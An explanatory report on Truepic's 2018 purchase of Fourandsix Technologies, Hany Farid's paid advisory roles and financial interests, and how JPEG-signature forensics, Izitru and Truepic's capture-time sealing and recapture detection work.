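# Truepic's acquisition of Fourandsix Technologies and Hany Farid's role at Truepic

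## The 2018 acquisition and Farid's position at Truepic since

In December 2018 Truepic bought the software and intellectual property of Fourandsix Technologies, and Hany Farid, the computer scientist who had co-founded Fourandsix, joined Truepic's board of advisors. Both were small American companies working on how people can know whether to trust a digital photograph. Fourandsix wrote software that examined existing photographs for signs of editing. Truepic makes a camera app that checks each photograph as the user takes it and then seals the file.

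Viewers can mistake a fake photograph for a real one, as when an insurer pays for damage that was added in Photoshop, but they can also dismiss a real photograph as fake. Farid raised this second danger in an interview for Axios' *Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes*, saying that democracy was in trouble when a president could call anything unwelcome fake. Software that detects forgeries is of limited help against such dismissals, because a photograph that passes every test for tampering might still be a very good forgery.

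### Two ways to check a photograph

Image forensics means examining an existing image file for signs of where it came from and whether someone altered it. Photoshop's clone tool copies pixels from one area to another, so an editor who uses it to hide an object leaves the same patch in two places. Shadows and reflections also provide evidence. An analyst can draw lines linking objects to their reflections, and if the lines don't meet where they should, someone may have combined two scenes. The file itself may also show signs of repeated compression, which suggest that somebody opened the photo and saved it again. Kevin Connor, Farid's co-founder, told Poynter (2012) that the pair had quickly given up on finding one "magic algorithm". A trained person has to weigh many clues.

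One of those clues is metadata, which is information about a photo stored alongside the picture. Cameras write much of it in a format called EXIF, which covers the camera model, time, settings and sometimes location. It can also include the last program that saved the file. EXIF metadata is useful but weak evidence, because cameras differ in what they record and editing software can change the entries.

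Truepic calls its method controlled capture. The user takes the photo inside an app that tests the device and the scene, so verification begins before there is a file to examine. Price (2018), in *Deepfake-Busting Apps Can Spot Even a Single Pixel Out of Place*, reproduced Farid's account of the method to MIT Technology Review. The software runs dozens of checks. It compares the phone's coordinates with its time zone, its altitude and nearby Wi-Fi networks, which makes the location harder to fake. It also checks whether the light in the image behaves as it would in a three-dimensional scene. Without this last check, a forger could photograph a fake displayed on a screen, which researchers call a rebroadcast attack.

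The app then has to seal what it has recorded with a hash and a cryptographic signature. A hash is a short value that software computes from a file. Identical copies have the same hash, but changing even one pixel produces a different one. A hash alone proves little, because someone who alters the photo can compute a new hash to go with it. The sealing party therefore also computes a signature with a secret key, which lets other people check who sealed the file and whether it has changed since.

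In *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, his written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Farid (2019) explained that the software extracts a unique fingerprint from the content at the moment of recording, signs it, and stores the result on a secure central server or a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite. Anyone who later finds a version of the photo online can compare it with the stored record. According to Axios, in 2018 Truepic kept fingerprints and metadata on its own servers and also used a blockchain.

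An analyst can try forensics on any photograph, including one taken years ago by a stranger, but usually finds evidence for or against editing rather than proof that the picture is genuine. Controlled capture provides much stronger evidence that a picture is genuine, but only for photographs that someone chose to take with the right software.

### The two companies

Craig Stack started Truepic in San Diego in 2016, de Crescenzo reports in *Truepic Acquires Image Forensics IP to Broaden Anti-Fraud Offering*. Truepic now also credits Jason Lyons, its lead engineer, as a co-founder. By the time of the deal, Stack was chief operating officer and Jeffrey McGregor was chief executive. The company employed 25 people and in June 2018 had reported an $8 million Series A, its first large round of venture funding.

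Insurers were the first businesses to take an interest in Truepic. They wanted to know that claim photos were legitimate, and some insurance claim software already included Truepic's technology. Human rights workers also used it to document war crimes. Controlled capture suits insurance unusually well because an insurer can tell a claimant which app to use, while a newspaper editor can't choose the app for a picture that has already spread online.

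Fourandsix, whose name is a pun on "forensics", was smaller still. Farid, a professor at Dartmouth College, was its chief technology officer. Connor was its president, according to CreativePro's *New Tools in Development to Help Spot Photoshop Fakery*. He had spent some fifteen years helping to sell Photoshop at Adobe, where he had been vice president of product management for the software. Customers there had often phoned to ask whether there was any way to detect an altered image.

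Sources give different dates for the start of Fourandsix, but the firm existed before 2014. Farid's own CV, attached to his 2019 testimony, lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer from 2011 to 2018. Poynter's 2012 article is consistent with this. Connor had left Adobe the year before and was already working with Farid, and their first detection product was in beta. In the press release announcing the purchase, Truepic (2018) wrote that Fourandsix had led its field "since 2014", which a reader could easily mistake for a founding date. The firm launched Izitru, its photo-testing website and app, that year. Poynter (2014) covered it in May as a new offering from a company that had already released a Photoshop extension, FourMatch. Truepic probably dated the whole firm by the product it was buying. The release also misspelled Connor's name as "Conner", so Truepic may not have checked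 the history closely.

### The deal

Truepic announced on 11 December 2018 that it was acquiring all of Fourandsix's intellectual property and software, including the code for Izitru, which the US defense research agency DARPA had licensed earlier that year. The companies did not disclose the price. De Crescenzo reported that Fourandsix was shutting down. Truepic called the deal an acquisition of the company in the headline of its release, but it described getting code, rights and Farid's advice, and did not mention staff or customers moving across.

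It is unclear what Connor did after the acquisition. McGregor praised "Hany and Kevin's work" in the release, but Truepic announced a role only for Farid, and neither Axios nor de Crescenzo reported one for Connor. Truepic does not list him among its executives or advisers today. He could have consulted for the company briefly, but there is no sign that he joined it.

McGregor explained to Axios why Truepic bought Fourandsix. Controlled capture would reach a large scale only if phone makers put it into their built-in camera apps and social media platforms adopted it too. McGregor acknowledged that this would probably take ten years, which was why Truepic had started with industries willing to pay now. In the meantime, people would still take nearly all of their photos without Truepic's software, and Izitru was meant to deal with those photos. In a Medium post that de Crescenzo quoted, McGregor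 wrote that "both approaches will be important tools" for restoring trust in images, and that a wider set of products would serve Truepic's partners better.

Farid gave a similar reason in the release, saying that combining the technologies promised "significant advances in returning trust" to what people see and hear online. His statement is weak evidence, since press releases rarely express doubts. McGregor's ten-year estimate is stronger evidence because it ran against his sales interest. He headed a company selling authentication at capture, yet he conceded that capture alone would leave most photographs unverified for perhaps a decade.

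### Farid's position, date by date

Farid was consulting for Truepic while he was still a principal of Fourandsix, the firm he had co-founded. MIT Technology Review's *Deepfake-busting apps can spot even a single pixel out of place* (2018), in the passage that Price reproduced, described Truepic as a company "which Farid consults for". The article came out on 1 November 2018, almost six weeks before Truepic announced that it was buying Fourandsix. Nobody has explained publicly whether the consulting grew out of the sale talks or came first.

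With the deal, Farid joined Truepic's board of advisors. Unlike a board of directors, which governs a company and can dismiss its chief executive, a board of advisors normally has no such authority, and its members help when the company asks. Nothing in Truepic's announcement suggests that Farid gained any control over the company.

The clearest statement about payment is from September 2019, when Farid wrote in a footnote to his House testimony that he was "a paid advisor" to Truepic. He attached the footnote to the passage recommending controlled capture to Congress, and did not give an amount. On the attached CV he described the post as "Senior Advisor & Board of Advisors", from 2018 to the present, and he used the same description in a CV he gave Congress that October.

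After that, the record consists of Truepic's own lists of advisers. Truepic (2023) named Farid as an existing member of the advisory board when Michael Chertoff, the former homeland security secretary, joined it in October 2023. Truepic (2024) named him again in May 2024, when Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, joined. In its next announcement, on 6 January 2026, Truepic (2026) introduced Kerry Whorton Cooper, a retail and technology executive, without naming any other advisers, so the announcement doesn't show whether Farid was still on the board.

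Truepic still lists Farid on its team page, *Our story*. The same list includes Cooper, so somebody at the company has edited it since January 2026 and left Farid in place. But his entry gives his title as professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and he has since left Berkeley. The safest reading is that Truepic publicly presents Farid as an adviser in 2026. The public record does not show whether Truepic still pays him or whether he still does any work for it.

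### What he did for Truepic

Farid's positions at Truepic are well documented, but his work there is not. In the 2018 release, Truepic said that he would support the development of a new product for detecting fraud in existing photos, and that his expertise would allow the company to introduce new computer vision tests and strengthen its core products. Both statements were about future work, and Truepic made them while publicizing the acquisition.

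Truepic gave Farid's name and university title in announcements in 2023 and 2024, but did not describe any work he had done since the acquisition or credit him with a product, test or method. His CVs give only a job title and a starting year for the role. He may have contributed a good deal, since companies seldom publish what their advisers tell them. The evidence so far supports only the claim that he advised Truepic, was paid for it in at least 2019, and let the company use his name for years afterwards.

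### His other posts, and the interests they create

Farid moved from Dartmouth to Berkeley in July 2019, with his professorship split evenly between the School of Information and electrical engineering and computer science. He returned to Dartmouth in 2026, according to Dartmouth College's faculty profile *Hany Farid* (2013, last updated in July 2026).

In June 2023 Farid took a second paid advisory post on the capture side, with the Content Authenticity Initiative. This group of media and technology companies, nonprofits and academics, led by Adobe, promotes an open standard for provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of an image. *From the darkroom to generative AI*, the first of six articles he wrote for the group, lists his role in its author note. Adobe also employed Connor and gave Farid's research a total of $110,000 in grants dated 2004, 2006 and 2008, and Truepic now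 counts it among its investors.

Farid's largest known commercial role is in deepfake detection, as co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal Security. The company sells tools for spotting deepfakes (images, audio or video synthesized by AI) and for catching people who use them to impersonate someone else. SecurityWeek's *GetReal Security Raises $17.5 Million to Tackle Gen-AI Threats* reported in March 2025 that Farid and the investment firm Ballistic Ventures had incubated the company for two years, and that it had launched publicly less than a year earlier. That would mean it began around 2022, before he joined the Content Authenticity Initiative.

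When it launched its platform that month, GetReal Security (2025) described automated forensic analysis of image, audio and video files, real-time monitoring of live audio and video streams, and a team of human investigators for difficult cases. In a funding release the same day, the company named Farid as a member of its board of directors (GetReal Security, 2025). Forgepoint Capital led the $17.5 million round, and the other investors included Cisco Investments, Capital One Ventures and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. In a May 2026 release, GetReal Security (2026) still listed both of his titles there. The Cairo Review's *Hany Farid*, a recent biography, lists both the GetReal post and his Dartmouth chair.

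So Farid has financial interests in both authenticating photos at capture and detecting fakes afterwards, though their size mostly has to be inferred. As a co-founder of GetReal, he probably owns part of the company, and its value presumably depends on customers believing that detection works. On the capture side, the known payments are for advice. By his own disclosure, Truepic was paying him in 2019, and his post at the Content Authenticity Initiative is also paid. He presumably also received something from the sale of Fourandsix, which he co-founded, but the terms are secret, so it isn't known whether that was cash or Truepic shares. If it was shares, he could still have a stake in Truepic's success even if he no longer advises the company.

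Farid's business interests have shifted since 2019 from capture toward detection, which matters for anyone quoting him. When he recommended controlled capture to Congress that year, his own forensics company had closed and a capture company was paying him, so his advice matched his financial interest. He also had ties to detection then, as his CV for that year includes a $1.2 million grant from Facebook for research on detecting tampered media. Since GetReal, his main known business interest has been in detection, so he now speaks against that interest when he points out the limits of forensic methods.

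GetReal and Truepic compete only in part. GetReal concentrates on impersonation, including on live calls, where a sealed photograph doesn't help. Truepic mostly verifies pictures and data that customers submit to businesses. But both sell to financial firms worried about AI-driven fraud, and both do better when buyers think fakes are a serious and growing threat. So although Farid's interests are divided over which technology works best, they all favor treating the threat as serious.

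## How Fourandsix's software tested a photograph

Fourandsix's products mostly examined how a camera or program had saved a photograph's file, rather than what the photograph showed. Most digital cameras saved photos as JPEGs, and the JPEG standard leaves many choices to the engineers who design a camera. Those choices form a pattern called a JPEG signature. This by-product of saving the file is unrelated to the cryptographic signature that Truepic's app creates. When a program such as Photoshop opens a photo and saves it again, the program's JPEG signature replaces the camera's.

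### How a camera saves a JPEG

The camera converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two color channels. It usually stores the color channels at half the resolution, then cuts every channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.

A calculation called the discrete cosine transform turns the 64 pixel values in a block into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient measures how strongly one pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, contributes to the block. Most of the loss comes in the next step, when the encoder divides each coefficient by a number from a quantization table and rounds the result:

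F̂(u,v) = round( F(u,v) / q(u,v) )

Here F(u,v) is the coefficient at position (u,v), q(u,v) is the number at the same position in the table, and F̂(u,v) is the whole number stored in the file. To display the photo, software multiplies F̂ by q, which gives only an approximation of F.

Suppose the finest brightness pattern in a block has a coefficient of 17. One Canon EOS Rebel XTi table has a 5 in the matching position, so the camera divides 17 by 5 to get 3.4 and stores 3, which becomes 15 on display. A Nikon D40 table has a 3 there, so the Nikon stores 6, which becomes 18. One of the tables Flickr used for shrinking photos has a 40, which gives 0.425, so Flickr stores 0 and loses that detail.

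Finally, the encoder packs the whole numbers with Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common values and loses no information. Engineers can choose these codes too. Programs need both the quantization tables and the Huffman codes to decode the picture, so the file has to include them, and anyone can read them.

### From file format to camera signature

In 2011, *Digital Image Authentication from JPEG Headers*, by Kee, Johnson and Farid, turned these choices into a list of 576 numbers. The full-size image supplies 284 of them: 2 for its dimensions, 192 for three 8 × 8 quantization tables, and 90 for the Huffman codes. Most cameras also put a small preview, or thumbnail, in the file. The thumbnail is usually a JPEG with its own tables, so it supplies another 284 numbers. If a camera makes no JPEG thumbnail, those values are all zero, which also helps distinguish it from other cameras.

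The last 8 numbers come from the EXIF metadata. Five count the entries in its standard sections, one counts any extra sections, one counts the entries in those, and one counts errors where a manufacturer has departed from the standard. A forger can easily change the camera name from Nikon to Canon, but the counts and the rest of the signature will still be those of a Nikon.

To learn how distinctive these signatures are, the researchers downloaded about 10 million photos that Flickr had tagged as originals. They removed duplicates and anything that looked edited, such as files with missing metadata, mismatched dates, the name of an editing program, or dimensions that the camera could not produce, which left 2.2 million photos. They then kept only combinations of make, model and signature that occurred at least 25 times, which left about 1.3 million photos from 773 camera and phone models.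 The database held 9,163 of these combinations, which the researchers call configurations, because each resolution or quality setting can produce its own signature.

About 62% of the images had a signature unique to one camera model, and 99% had one unique to a single manufacturer. The full-size image's values alone distinguished 12.9% of configurations, the thumbnail's 1.1%, and the EXIF counts 8.8%, compared with 69.1% for everything combined. The largest group of cameras with the same signature had 14 members, all from Sony's DSC series. The researchers also compared the cameras' tables and codes with those of eight versions of Photoshop, at every quality setting, and found no overlap.

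The 62% figure measures how well a signature picks out one camera model, not how accurately the method spots fakes. Checking for an original only requires telling the named camera apart from editing software, so the Photoshop result matters more for that purpose. But the researchers did not test the method on photos whose history they knew, so the study gives no error rates. They also dropped some 0.9 million photos that had passed every check for editing but whose combination was too rare. Some of those were probably edited, but others must have been genuine photos taken on unusual settings, and photos like that would have no match in the database.

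### A cropped photo and an untouched one

If someone opens a 2592 × 3888 pixel photo from a Canon EOS Rebel XTi in Photoshop, crops it to 2000 × 3000 and saves it, the metadata still list the Canon as the camera. The forensic software therefore looks up the reference signatures for that model. The photo fails the comparison because its new dimensions match none of the signatures, and neither do its quantization tables, which Photoshop has replaced with its own. The software can also identify the tables as Photoshop's.

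The comparison can also fail if the owner uploads the untouched original to Flickr. At the time of the study, Flickr shrank some photos to 1024 pixels on the longer side, often saving them with one of its own two tables. A downloaded copy could then measure 683 × 1024 pixels and contain Flickr's table instead of Canon's. If the software recognizes Flickr's table, that suggests Flickr's resaving caused the mismatch. But somebody could have edited the photo before uploading it, and Flickr's save would have erased the signature that revealed the edit.

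Social networks cause the same failure. Connor told Poynter (2014) that they automatically recompress and modify files "to the point that we can't verify them any more". So the test worked worst on the photos journalists most often needed to check.

### FourMatch and the partial match

Fourandsix first sold the signature test in 2012, in its Photoshop extension FourMatch. According to PetaPixel's *FourMatch*, it cost $890 with a year of updates and came with more than 70,000 signatures, covering over 2,400 camera and phone models as well as editing programs and online services. The services included Facebook and Picasa, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Professor Can Tell From the Pixels That Your Photo's Been 'Shopped*. A panel beside the open photo showed a green light if the signature fully matched the camera named in the metadata, yellow if the file named a camera but the signature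 didn't fully match, and red if the camera information was missing.

CreativePro's *FourMatch, the lie detector for photos* described a match, shown in green, as strong evidence that a photo was authentic, and the lack of one as a sign only that manipulation was more likely.

The yellow light covered everything from a composite to an untouched photo from a new camera, and Fourandsix patented a way to sort these cases. The US patent office granted the original patent, with Farid and Connor as inventors, in May 2015. *Photo Forensics Using Image Signatures* (Farid and Connor, 2015), a follow-up patent application, gives an example with thirteen rules that the software tries in order until one fits. FourMatch probably worked in much the same way, since the application names it as an example and describes a window with the same three lights.

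The cropped Canon photo would probably meet the first rule. Its compression matches a known editing program and none of the camera's reference signatures, and Photoshop will usually have changed the modification date. The software would then report that the image is probably modified. A later rule applies when the compression and thumbnail still match the camera but the dimensions do not, which can happen because some programs can crop a JPEG without recompressing it. If the database covers that camera well, the software reports that the image may have been cropped.

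Other rules indicate that a photo may be an original. If everything matches one signature except the metadata, and the dates agree, the software reports that the photo is likely an untouched original. If the full signature belongs to a different model from the same manufacturer, the photo may still be an original, and the database may be incomplete. Under three of the thirteen rules, the software reports that it is difficult to draw a conclusion.

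Farid and Connor also acknowledged that in isolated cases a camera has the same compression settings as an editing program or online service. This qualifies the 2011 finding of no overlap, which covered only Photoshop.

### Izitru

Fourandsix launched Izitru in May 2014. Individuals could upload a JPEG for free through the website or the iPhone app. Izitru ran six automatic tests on the photo and gave it a public page with a trust rating. Businesses could pay to run the tests through a programming interface.

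PetaPixel's *Izitru* lists the six tests by name. Fourandsix did not explain all of them in detail, but most of the names refer to familiar forensic techniques:

- Device signature analysis was the test from FourMatch, as Imaging Resource's *Is it a hoax, or is it true?* (2014) noted.
- JPEG structure analysis probably checked the type and order of the segments that make up the file, which also vary between cameras and programs.
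- Double JPEG detection looked for traces of a second compression. If a camera divides a coefficient by 5, the decoded values are multiples of 5. If a program then divides by 3, the values 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 become 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7, while 1, 4 and 6 almost never occur. A single compression doesn't leave such gaps.
- JPEG coefficient analysis presumably looked more broadly at whether the coefficients had the statistics of a camera's first save.
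- Sensor pattern analysis looked for traces of the camera's sensor. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, explains that imperfections in real sensors add noise to the image. Matching that noise to one particular camera requires other photos from it, which Izitru would seldom have had, so the test probably checked for a more general pattern.
- JPEG ghost detection looks for a region with a different compression history from the rest. The software re-saves the photo at many quality levels, and a region pasted in from a lower-quality file changes unusually little at its old level.

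The best rating, High Trust, meant that nobody had edited the file since capture. Medium Trust meant no obvious tampering but a questionable result on at least one test. The lower ratings were Undetermined File History, for inconclusive results, and Potential File Modification, for a file that somebody had at least re-saved.

The software could not assign the lowest rating, No Trust. Viewers who doubted a photo could press a challenge button, and if enough of them did, Fourandsix's staff examined it with other methods, such as searching for cloned areas and analyzing the lighting. They gave a No Trust rating only if they found clear evidence of manipulation.

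Connor told Poynter that the automatic tests were for "proving that a file is the original from a camera", not for proving manipulation. A camera saves files in a limited number of ways, so software can check a photo against a list of them, but nobody can list all the ways to fake a picture. Connor added that tests for specific signs of manipulation were more open to interpretation and so unsuitable for automated use by untrained people. A low rating therefore meant only that Izitru had not confirmed the file as an original, though viewers could easily take the label "Potential File Modification" under a photo as an accusation.

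The Izitru app could also take photos itself and upload them directly, before any other program could re-save them. Connor wanted people to verify important photos before sharing them. Fourandsix was already asking photographers to act at the moment of capture four years before it sold its technology to Truepic. Connor acknowledged to Poynter the difficulty that people had to know the app existed and think of using it when something newsworthy happened.

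### What reviewers found

Most complaints were about re-saved files. In Digital Trends' *Real or fake?*, Izitru marked a genuine photo as suspect after reviewers edited and saved it in Adobe Lightroom. Knibbs pointed out in *Image analyzer Izitru shows you when a photo has been faked* that Izitru would flag a photo that had only been resized, without explaining what had changed. Popular Photography's *Izitru Website Promises To Help You Prove Your Image Isn't Altered* reported the same complaint from readers' comments on other sites. It also said that many edited images were getting through, but gave no examples.

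For *Detect edited photos with image analyzer Izitru*, Kastrenakes uploaded a picture of Jeff Goldblum's body with another person's face. Izitru's result page reported that someone had re-saved the file since capture, so it might have been modified. This was accurate, but Izitru would have reported the same for an unedited photo downloaded from Facebook. The reviewers' successful tests are therefore weak evidence that Izitru could detect edits. PetaPixel's reviewer was satisfied when Izitru rejected a well-known fake hurricane photo, but a genuine hurricane photo copied from the web would probably have failed too.

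A more serious complaint from Digital Trends was that two unedited photos, one straight from a camera and one from a smartphone, received only Medium Trust, while a photo from another camera got the top rating. Re-saving doesn't explain those results. The database may have lacked the right signatures, or another of the six tests may have been too strict.

According to Truepic, DARPA licensed Izitru in 2018 for its media forensics program, MediFor. DARPA's *Media Forensics* explains that the program was needed because existing forensic tools were not robust or scalable enough and no platform could carry out a complete, automated analysis. Izitru's quick automatic tests fit the program's aim, although Axios noted that they handled only still images. De Crescenzo and Axios both mentioned the license when covering Truepic's announcement, but neither reported the license's terms or what DARPA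 did with the software.

### Ways around the test, and AI-generated images

Kee and colleagues admitted that a determined forger could copy a camera's signature, alter the picture, and save it again with the camera's exact settings. They considered this beyond the popular editing software available in 2011, but a forger who can write code can find every value needed in the file header. Double JPEG detection offers some protection, because forging the header does not remove traces of an earlier compression.

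A rebroadcast attack, in which someone photographs a screen or print, doesn't require forging a header because the camera writes a genuine signature. Truepic's McGregor told Digital Trends that people had tried photographing other photos for insurance claims early on. Staged scenes also pass the signature test, since it covers only what happens to the file after the photo is taken.

The database also needs constant updating because manufacturers keep releasing cameras and phones, and genuine photos from new models will fail until someone collects their signatures. Photographers cause the opposite problem when they shoot in RAW, a format that keeps the sensor's data largely unprocessed, and convert to JPEG on a computer. Kee and colleagues noticed that these files can be difficult to distinguish from JPEGs directly from a camera.

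The signature test can't establish that AI made an image. The software that saves an AI-generated image normally leaves no camera signature, so FourMatch would show yellow or red, as it would for a family photo downloaded from Facebook. At best, FourMatch could name the program that saved the file, if its database included that program and nobody had re-saved the image since.

A full match with a camera is evidence against AI generation, because it suggests that a camera wrote the file. But the signature depends on how the file was written, not on where the pixels came from, so a photograph of an AI image on a screen will also match fully. AI also makes it easier to forge a header convincingly. A generator can produce a picture that has never been saved as a JPEG, so when a forger saves it with a camera's settings, double JPEG detection will find no earlier compression.

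## How Truepic seals a photo at capture, and where forensics fits

Fourandsix had to work out a photo's history from the finished file. Truepic's own app makes the file, so the company has less to work out.

### One photo, from phone to insurer

Suppose a driver files a claim for a dented bumper. The insurer texts or emails a link, and the driver installs Truepic Vision, the inspection app Truepic sells to businesses. According to Hildreth's 2024 help page, *What is Truepic?*, the app can't access photos already on the phone, so the driver has to take a new one.

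The app checks whether the phone is jailbroken or rooted, meaning someone has removed the manufacturer's limits on its software. The owner of such a phone could feed the app a stored picture instead of the camera's output, or fake the sensor readings. All the other steps depend on this check, which catches only modifications that Truepic knows how to recognize.

The app takes the picture itself. Truepic's *Why preventing digital media fraud is more effective* also lists a test that the image comes from the phone's camera. Together, these steps stop the driver from submitting a file edited in Photoshop or generated by AI, but they don't establish what was in front of the lens.

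Truepic then checks the phone's clock against a time-stamping authority, an outside service that certifies the time, so the driver can't backdate the photo to a day when the policy was in force. It also checks for faked GPS coordinates, and Truepic advertises a warning for photos taken far from the expected address. A forger would have to fake several readings that agree with each other. But even accurate readings show only when and where the driver photographed the dent, not when or where something hit the car.

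The software hashes the photo and its data and signs the result, which exposes any later change. This assumes the signing key stays secret and nothing altered the image before signing. Sherif Hanna, then a Truepic vice president, told the Mack Institute, a research center at the Wharton business school, that the company tried to get as close as possible to the instant the camera created the image.

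Finally, the app sends the photo straight to Truepic's server, which runs further tests on it. The insurer's claims handler sees the photo with its time, location and any warnings, and decides what to do. The handler has to trust Truepic as well as the driver's phone. Farid, then a consultant to the company, acknowledged this to MIT Technology Review in 2018, and warned that companies selling such apps might put profit ahead of security.

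### From a blockchain to a signed file

Truepic's early design relied more on its server. In Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news*, McGregor described the phone's camera as just a "lens" for a software camera running on the server. The photo reached the server within about 12 seconds. The server added its own time stamp, ran its image tests, hashed the data and sent the hash to Bitcoin's blockchain. Truepic put a watermark and a serial number on each photo, and the recipient used the number to open a verification page.

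If someone later altered the stored photo, it would no longer match the hash in the public ledger. But the ledger couldn't show that the photo was genuine when it reached the server. Because the server computed the hash, a photo changed on the way there would have been hashed in its altered form. *Proof of image authentication on a blockchain* (McGregor, Stack and colleagues, 2019), a patent that Truepic applied for in August 2018, describes a phone that computes a hash itself and submits it to the ledger, which would narrow that gap.

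Truepic also kept the full originals, reasoning that people documenting a war zone might need to delete the app and its pictures immediately. A stored original also lets a viewer see what an altered copy used to look like, whereas with only a hash, the viewer can tell only that something has changed. Truepic's British rival Serelay stored just a hundred or so values calculated from each image, which Serelay considered better for privacy.

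The later design stores the evidence in the photo file itself. Truepic's *Lens Documentation* describes an ordinary-looking JPEG with signed data in APP11, a segment of the file reserved for extra information. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature without looking the photo up on Truepic's server.

Hanna had argued that a proprietary system would never reach the scale of the internet, and Truepic later helped write an open standard, C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Qualcomm (2024) explains that software using the standard applies hashes and signatures when it creates a photo or video, and records details such as the time and the device. The signed record that accompanies the file is called Content Credentials.

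Truepic does not seem to have announced when it stopped using a blockchain. Hanna described signatures and a blockchain record together before the coalition existed, so the designs overlapped for a while. In its current descriptions of Vision, Truepic mentions the time-stamping authority instead. The authority can also show that a photo existed by a certain time, but users have to trust the organization that runs it, whereas many independent computers maintain Bitcoin's record.

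### A true photograph of a false scene

The driver could still find a picture of a worse dent online, display it on a monitor and photograph the monitor with Truepic's app. The signature would be valid because the phone hasn't been tampered with, the time and location are right, and nobody changes the file afterwards, even though the photo doesn't show real damage to the driver's car.

*Rebroadcast Attacks*, a 2018 conference paper by Fan, Agarwal and Farid, lists four ways to do this: photographing a print, photographing a monitor, scanning a print and taking a screenshot. Truepic's app accepts only photos it takes itself. That restriction blocks scans and screenshots, but not photos of prints or monitors. *Scoop*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, describes the attack as very effective against all provenance-based techniques and proposes measuring depth to detect it.

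Truepic therefore has to examine the picture as well as seal it, which takes forensic skill. *Systems and methods for detecting image recapture* (Rice, Stayton and Hughes, 2023), a Truepic patent, describes a method that uses two scores. The first comes from a neural network that looks for visual traces of a screen or print, such as muted colors, visible pixels and moiré, the wavy pattern that often appears when a camera records a screen. The second comes from the phone's data. If the lens focused at six inches on what appears to be a landscape, the camera was probably photographing a picture of one. A photo of a front door is also suspect if the camera was pointing at the floor. Another model combines the two scores into a probability that the photo is a recapture.

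For video, the software can estimate the camera's path from how the scene shifts between frames and compare it with the path recorded by the motion sensors. If someone films a monitor showing a snowboarder's descent, the camera appears to move quickly downhill while the phone hardly moves. The inventors also suggest playing tones too high to hear and using the phone's microphone to detect a nearby flat surface. A patent covers what a company might build, so it doesn't establish which of these tests Truepic runs.

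McGregor told Digital Trends that Truepic could recognize flat surfaces "with a high degree of accuracy", but gave no figure. Fan and colleagues measured their own detector, a neural network trained on small blocks from 14,500 originals and 14,500 rebroadcast images. It classified 98.6% of the test blocks correctly. When they made tiny changes to the rebroadcast blocks, calculated to mislead the network, its detection rate fell from 98.5% to 0.005%. Retraining the network on the altered blocks helped it recognize those, but not the next round of altered blocks. Requiring the attacker to fool every earlier network at once made the changes much more conspicuous, until the researchers had the attack proceed in smaller steps.

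Controlled capture makes this attack on the forensic test harder, though it can't replace the test. The attacker in the experiment edits the image after recapturing it and knows exactly how the detector works. On an uncompromised phone, Truepic's app leaves no opportunity for that edit, and in the patent's design the detector runs on a server, where the forger can't reach it. A forger could alter the picture on the monitor instead, but photographing it would probably destroy such small changes.

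Truepic also runs a reverse image search, which flags photos that are already online or were previously submitted to Vision. This could catch a borrowed photo of a dent. An AI-generated dent may have no earlier copy, in which case only the picture-of-a-picture test could catch it. Neither test would detect that a driver had made a real dent worse with a hammer.

### Whether any of this came from Fourandsix

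Truepic could already detect photos of photos before it bought Fourandsix. McGregor described the tests in the Digital Trends interview, which Schonauer (2018) linked to in *State of the Art* on 13 February 2018, ten months before the deal. Farid's CV dates his role at Truepic from 2018 without giving a month, so he could have started before or after that interview. There is no public account of what he worked on as a consultant.

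The recapture patent began as a provisional application in January 2020, after Farid had become an adviser, but it names neither him nor Connor as an inventor. It cites 121 US patents and applications, including Farid and Connor's application on image signatures. This suggests that someone considered their work relevant, but not that Truepic reused their code. The patent cites several papers on detecting photographed screens, none of them by Farid. However, Agarwal, his former doctoral student, lists two papers on the subject that they published together in 2018.

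In the patent, Rice and colleagues propose comparing a photo's metadata with "fingerprints" of known editing software, an approach that resembles FourMatch. But the description is too general to trace to Fourandsix. Fourandsix's main technique would also be of little use inside Truepic's app, because a photo of a screen would pass it and Truepic already knows which program saved a file that its own app made. Farid may have advised on detection in private, and Truepic's engineers may have borrowed from Izitru, but there is no public evidence of either.

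### The forensic product Truepic promised

Fourandsix's methods were better suited to the new product that Truepic promised in 2018, which would check photos taken without Truepic's software. Truepic told Axios that it expected to extend Izitru from still images to video. In its press release, it even wrote in the present tense that it used "industry-leading image forensics" to help customers evaluate traditional photos and videos.

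There is no sign that the product was ever released. Truepic doesn't seem to have announced a launch, a name or customers for it, or said that it dropped the plan. In September 2019, Farid (2019) described Truepic to Congress only as a company that develops controlled capture.

By September 2021 Truepic was arguing against trying to detect fakes after capture. When it announced $26 million in new funding, it promoted its camera technology as proving what is real "rather than trying to detect what is fake" and mentioned no forensic product (Truepic, 2021). In an article published the next day, McGregor told Tech Brew (2021) that detection after capture was not a viable way forward.

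Wu (2021), in *Welcoming Truepic to the M12 portfolio*, gave a different impression, writing that Truepic could also identify "post-capture manipulation" with its own detection algorithms. Wu's fund, Microsoft's M12, had led the investment, and he was joining Truepic's board, so he presumably knew the technology well. But he may have meant the tests that Truepic's server runs on photos from its own app, and he didn't mention Fourandsix.

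Vision does not fill the gap, because its users can't upload existing photos, as Hildreth confirms in *Using Truepic Vision FAQ*. Truepic probably didn't release a product for outside photos between Vision's debut in 2018 and the introduction of its Risk Network in 2025. The best clue is that Truepic introduced the Risk Network as its most significant product expansion since Vision. If it did release a product for outside photos in between, it considered that product less important than the Risk Network.

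The end of Izitru is just as poorly documented. Fourandsix was shutting down at the time of the sale, but Izitru seems to have had no separate closing notice, and it is unclear what happened to the public pages it had created for users' photos. One patent listing still shows Fourandsix as the owner of Farid and Connor's original patent, though it may be out of date.

### Truepic Vision and the Risk Network

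Truepic has instead put more effort into spotting suspicious phones. According to Truepic's *Case study*, Vision runs more than 50 fraud tests on every device and the content it captures, compared with the "over 20" that Hanna mentioned in the earlier interview. Truepic describes many of these tests without giving error rates, so the higher count doesn't show how much more fraud the tests catch.

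On 25 September 2025, the company announced the Risk Network, which Truepic (2025) described as an opt-in system through which customers, mainly financial firms, can share warnings. If one lender flags a phone for a faked location and the same phone turns up in an application to another lender, the second lender gets an alert. Truepic anonymizes the flags, so the second lender doesn't learn which company raised the flag.

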